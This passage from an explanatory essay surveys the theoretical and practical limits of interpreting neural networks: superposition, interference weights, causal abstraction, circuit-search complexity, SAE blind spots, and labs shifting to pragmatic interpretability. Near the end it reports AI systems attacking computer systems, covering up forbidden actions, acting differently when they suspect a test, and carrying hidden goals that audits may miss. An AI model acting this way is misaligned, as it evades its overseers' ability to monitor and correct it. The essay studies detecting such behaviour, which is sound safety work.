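The formula for "any decoder" is a classical result, and Garg and colleagues proved the bounds for dot products. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed with the best decoder and roughly quadruples them with dot products. But squaring the number of possible features only roughly doubles the dimensions needed in either case. The number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width, even if each feature must be read with a dot product, as long as few are active together.

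The upper bound holds because $k$ active features can't together produce an error of more than $\varepsilon$ if no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

This guarantee holds for every possible input, but ordinary inputs need much less. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If the interference from 50 active features all had the same sign, the error would be about 0.78. The signs are usually mixed, so much of the interference cancels, and the typical error is about 0.11, as in the earlier discussion of MLP neurons.

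An SAE's encoder uses only dot products, a constant and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that additions like these to dot products don't significantly increase the number of readable features, so an SAE could miss features that a slower decoder would recover. But the network is similarly limited, because its next layer also reads the stream through weighted sums. If no weighted sum can detect a feature, the next layer can't easily use it, although several layers together might be able to decode it.

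Their analysis also complicates the idea that a feature has one direction. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6). A dot product with (1, 0) gives 1 for "cat" but also 0.8 for "happy", while a dot product with (1, −4/3) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best direction for reading a feature can therefore be quite different from the direction for adding or removing it. A researcher who uses one direction for both purposes may wrongly conclude that a clean feature mixes several concepts.

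### Computing with more features than neurons

A layer can store a number of features exponential in its width, but it can compute far fewer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni and colleagues constructed networks of width $d$ that carry out the steps of a sparse logical circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, a layer of width $d$ can compute at most about $d^2$ features, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a width of 4,096, these figures are about 262,000 and 17 million.

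Even a complete list of the features would not be enough to read the network like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features influence one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. A table of the possible connections among a million features has a trillion entries. If each feature affected only itself, the table would have a rank of a million, but a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions limits the rank to 4,096. Some connections must therefore exist only because the features' directions overlap.

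The three directions at 120 degrees give an example of such a connection. The dot product between features 1 and 2 is −0.5, so someone reading the weights might conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2. But if the features never occur together and a ReLU removes negative values, this suppression has no effect.

Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they linked were never active together. In a toy model, a connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the researchers had trained the model to implement. These findings suggest that researchers can use data to filter out much of the interference. But an explanation that depends on which features occur together in one collection of text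 may fail on other kinds of text, so it isn't the context-independent account that someone reading a program expects.

### Too many explanations

A theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raises the worry that a network has too many readable explanations, whereas the worry so far has been that it might have none.

The theorem concerns causal abstraction, a common way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named steps, such as "identify the animal, then recall how many legs it has", and a map that links the network's activations to the value at each step. The researcher then changes a value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer.

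Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Suppose a layer has a different activation for every input. The activation then identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute from it whatever the algorithm needs at each step. The map, rather than the network, then does the computation that produces the match. In one experiment, such a map reached 100% accuracy on a language task with a randomly initialised model that could not do the task.

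Taken literally, the theorem refutes step 4, because every code matches some algorithm with readable steps if the map is unrestricted. But this refutation is unsatisfying because it works equally well for a network that has learned nothing.

The dilemma in the title is that a linear map may miss what the network represents, while a more powerful map may find things that aren't there, and there's no principled way to choose a point between the two. This is a serious problem for the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because they use an entire language model to turn an activation into text, and that model can do a lot of computation of its own.

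Scientists in other fields face a similar problem. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten measurements taken at different points, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a law. A simple formula that also predicts new measurements is much better evidence. Similarly, a map is more convincing if it is small compared with the network, works on new kinds of input, and fails on random weights. These criteria rule out most of the absurd explanations, but they don't identify a single correct one.

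*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several popular methods besides causal abstraction, including SAEs and readouts, that can give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested a great many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests.

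A search through a large dictionary can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher labels 20 prompts as honest or deceptive and looks for an SAE entry that is active on exactly the deceptive ones. If 16 million entries were each active or inactive at random, about 15 of them would match the labels perfectly. Testing those 15 on another 20 labeled prompts would almost certainly eliminate them all.

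Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. They attribute much of the difficulty in explaining networks to identifiability, or whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation. Dictionaries that differ between training runs are a symptom of the same problem.

Some evidence also suggests that networks' own units are not arbitrary. Zhou and Klindt automatically scored each neuron's interpretability and looked for the most similar neuron in another network. In all 12 comparisons among four image networks, more interpretable neurons tended to have closer counterparts. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. Between two monkeys' visual areas, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

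### The cost of searching

A network could have a short, correct explanation that nobody can find in a reasonable time. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in an MLP. A typical problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's behaviour.

Trying every set of neurons is impractical even for tiny networks. Sixty neurons have more than a billion billion subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would take over 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that for many of these problems no cleverer method always works, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. Many remain intractable even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would do.

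The word "always" makes the result weaker than it sounds. A problem is intractable in this sense if some networks make it hard, and the proofs construct such networks by encoding difficult logic puzzles in the weights. Nobody has shown that networks trained on text resemble them. Arora and colleagues found their small circuit for subject–verb agreement with a fast approximate method. They can't be sure it is the smallest, but a reader doesn't need the smallest circuit to understand how the network handles agreement.

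Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't work without. If neurons are added one at a time, in any order, the set goes from failing to working at some point, and a binary search can find such a point. For the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 19 tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, which would make it harder to understand.

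### Important features that barely show

Researchers usually look for features in the parts of a network's activity that vary most. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation Biases* that this can mislead researchers badly. Their argument builds on experiments in which networks learned to output both simple features, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute, and complex ones such as XOR. Even when a network output both perfectly, the simple features often accounted for much more of the variance in its activity.

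The loss function of an SAE turns this bias into a blind spot. Take a feature that is present at strength $s$, with a direction at right angles to all the others. The SAE has to choose a strength $f$ for its entry that minimises

$$(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The best choice is $f = s - \lambda/2$ if $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature at strength 3 gets an entry at strength 2.5, and a feature at strength 0.4 gets no entry. The loss does not measure how much the network's behaviour depends on a feature, so the weaker feature is left out even if the behaviour depends heavily on it.

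The Jacobian lens experiments suggest that the bias is real in large models, since the lens directions affected the answers far more than one would expect from their small share of the variance. The experiments also offer a remedy, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions by their effect on the output rather than their size, so a small but influential direction could still stand out. Lampinen and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against methods that only observe activity than against methods that measure what happens when someone changes it.

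They also give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which is a way to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A computer can add two encrypted salaries and return the correct total, still encrypted, so that only the owner of the key can read it. The numbers in the computer's memory look like noise to anyone else. So a system can compute with a variable while its internal activity reveals almost nothing about the variable.

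This is the closest thing in this area to an in-principle limit. Yet the system has a short description: "decrypt with this key, and you will see two salaries and their sum." If the encryption holds, an outsider has no feasible way to find the key. The example therefore shows that a legible code can be practically impossible to read, which is different from the claim in step 4 that no method could make it legible.

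It also took cryptographers decades to design such systems. Ordinary training optimizes a network to predict text, not to hide its variables from an observer. A network that scrambled them thoroughly would have to use some of its capacity to unscramble them before each use.

### Whether there are basic parts to find

All these arguments assume that researchers have something definite to recover. Zhou and Klindt suggest that whether a true set of sparse variables exists may be a philosophical question "that no amount of data or theory will settle".

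In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt about the hypothesis that a network's activity consists entirely of features that each mean one thing and lie along one direction. Thousands of successful examples show only that some of the activity fits this description, because a method that searches for such features will return them even if the network also has activity of other kinds.

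A network might also have an aim that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that seemed to think it should get its queen out early, although no part of the program represented that idea. The tendency came from many parts working together. Someone could describe the tendency in a sentence and use it to predict the program's moves, but couldn't remove it by switching off a part that represents it.

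This possibility matters for goals. The plan to rhyme with "rabbit" had its own features, and suppressing them changed the line. But a general tendency to seek approval might be spread through every layer, as the tendency to bring the queen out early was spread through the chess program. A search for a late-layer feature would then find nothing because no such feature exists, rather than because it is too complicated for people to understand.

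In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Grindrod (2026) approaches the question through holism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings near one another. SAE features suggest instead that each meaning is a sum of parts, so that "king" might be masculine plus royal plus leader.

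Grindrod argues that the features don't look like such parts. In a passage from *Moby-Dick*, four features were noticeably active on the word "growing". One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that precede "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs about the body. The "grow" feature contributed the most, and it is no more basic than the word itself. In a sample of 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, many were highly specific, such as one for roofing materials and another for pilots' credentials.

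The sparsity penalty can also give features odd exceptions. A dictionary with one entry for women's names and another for the name Lily would have to use both whenever Lily appears. It can reduce the penalty by learning an entry for women's names other than Lily. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of entries to favour general features. Grindrod mentions them as a partial remedy but finds that their features don't look like basic meanings either.

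Reconstruction does not answer this objection. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, and a small stock of them could reproduce many words. But the strips would reflect the typeface and the way the sheets were cut, not what the words mean.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older problem about dividing meanings into parts. If "red" contains the meaning "coloured", it should be possible to remove "coloured" and keep the rest, but it's hard to imagine what the rest would be. The problem is even stranger when features vary in strength, because a network can halve the strength of the "royal" feature in "king", and no word exists for the result.

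These are good reasons to doubt that SAE features are the basic units of meaning, but much weaker reasons to doubt that people can read activations, a conclusion Grindrod doesn't draw. An ordinary dictionary defines every word using other words, none of them basic, and people still use it successfully. Similarly, people can use the label "forms of the word 'grow'" to predict when a feature is active and what removing it does, whether or not growth is a basic concept.

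The exceptions are more of a threat to legibility. "Women's names except Lily" is still short and accurate, but for a feature with two thousand exceptions, researchers would have to choose between a short description that is often wrong and an accurate one that is too long to be read. They can measure how often this happens in late layers, but they can't predict it from holism.

### Two laboratories change direction

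Some of the most experienced researchers in reverse-engineering networks no longer make it their main goal. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress on tasks with a clear result. It urged other researchers to do the same.

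In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. Researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested, and adding a simple direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view more starkly when he introduced an interview with him on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Wiblin said that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability research is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

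Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Much of Lindsey's explanation is about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what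 the models were "thinking" at the time.

Difficulty was another reason. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven hard, while turning its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The two decisions are meaningful evidence. Both teams had money, skill, access to leading models and strong reasons to want the ambitious project to work. It's hard to believe that both would have changed course if late layers had split easily into readable parts.

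But they aren't a proof, and neither team presents them as one. A team that needs results within 18 months should drop a project that would take ten years, even if it were certain to succeed. When a simple steering direction beats a complex method, that shows which tool is more useful today, but not whether the rest of the activation is unreadable. The teams also judged the work by the effort it takes now, which is changing because AI agents can run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. Experienced people disagree too. In the same year that Anthropic changed direction, Cammarata looked at neurons and drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

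### Complete explanations and particular questions

A counting argument that needs almost no assumptions limits how short a complete explanation can be. There are at most $2^b$ descriptions that are $b$ bits long, so they can distinguish at most $2^b$ networks. If a network's weights contain a billion bits of information that can't be compressed, an exact description also needs about a billion bits, or roughly 20 million words of ordinary text. No future method can avoid this limit. A person could read an accurate summary, but it would have to omit some of this information.

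Few people who want to understand a network need an exact description of all of it. They may want to know whether it selected a rhyme before starting the line, or whether a loan application failed because of the applicant's postcode. The answer can be a single sentence, which researchers can test by changing one thing and observing the result. The limits on storage, the tangled weights between features and the millions of possible conjunctions do not add to the length of the answer, although they make it harder to find.

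Particular questions can also be hard to answer. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit for a single behaviour is intractable in the worst case, and homomorphic encryption can hide a single variable. In these cases, the answer is hard to find even if it is short.

Asking whether a hidden goal is affecting a particular reply concerns one computation, but confidently ruling out any hidden goal in the model requires looking everywhere a goal might be. Whatever a method leaves unexplained could include a hidden goal. Some negative claims are easy to establish, for example that a program will never print a word its designers have blocked. There is no such shortcut for ruling out hidden goals, so most of the limits on complete explanation apply here too.

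Even an incomplete search can lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose one model in ten has such a goal, and a search finds these goals 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 1%. If the search instead succeeded 15% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 9%. That is about the success rate reported for AI agents that used natural language autoencoders in one auditing test. Such rates come from models with planted goals, so they may be too high for goals that arose by accident.
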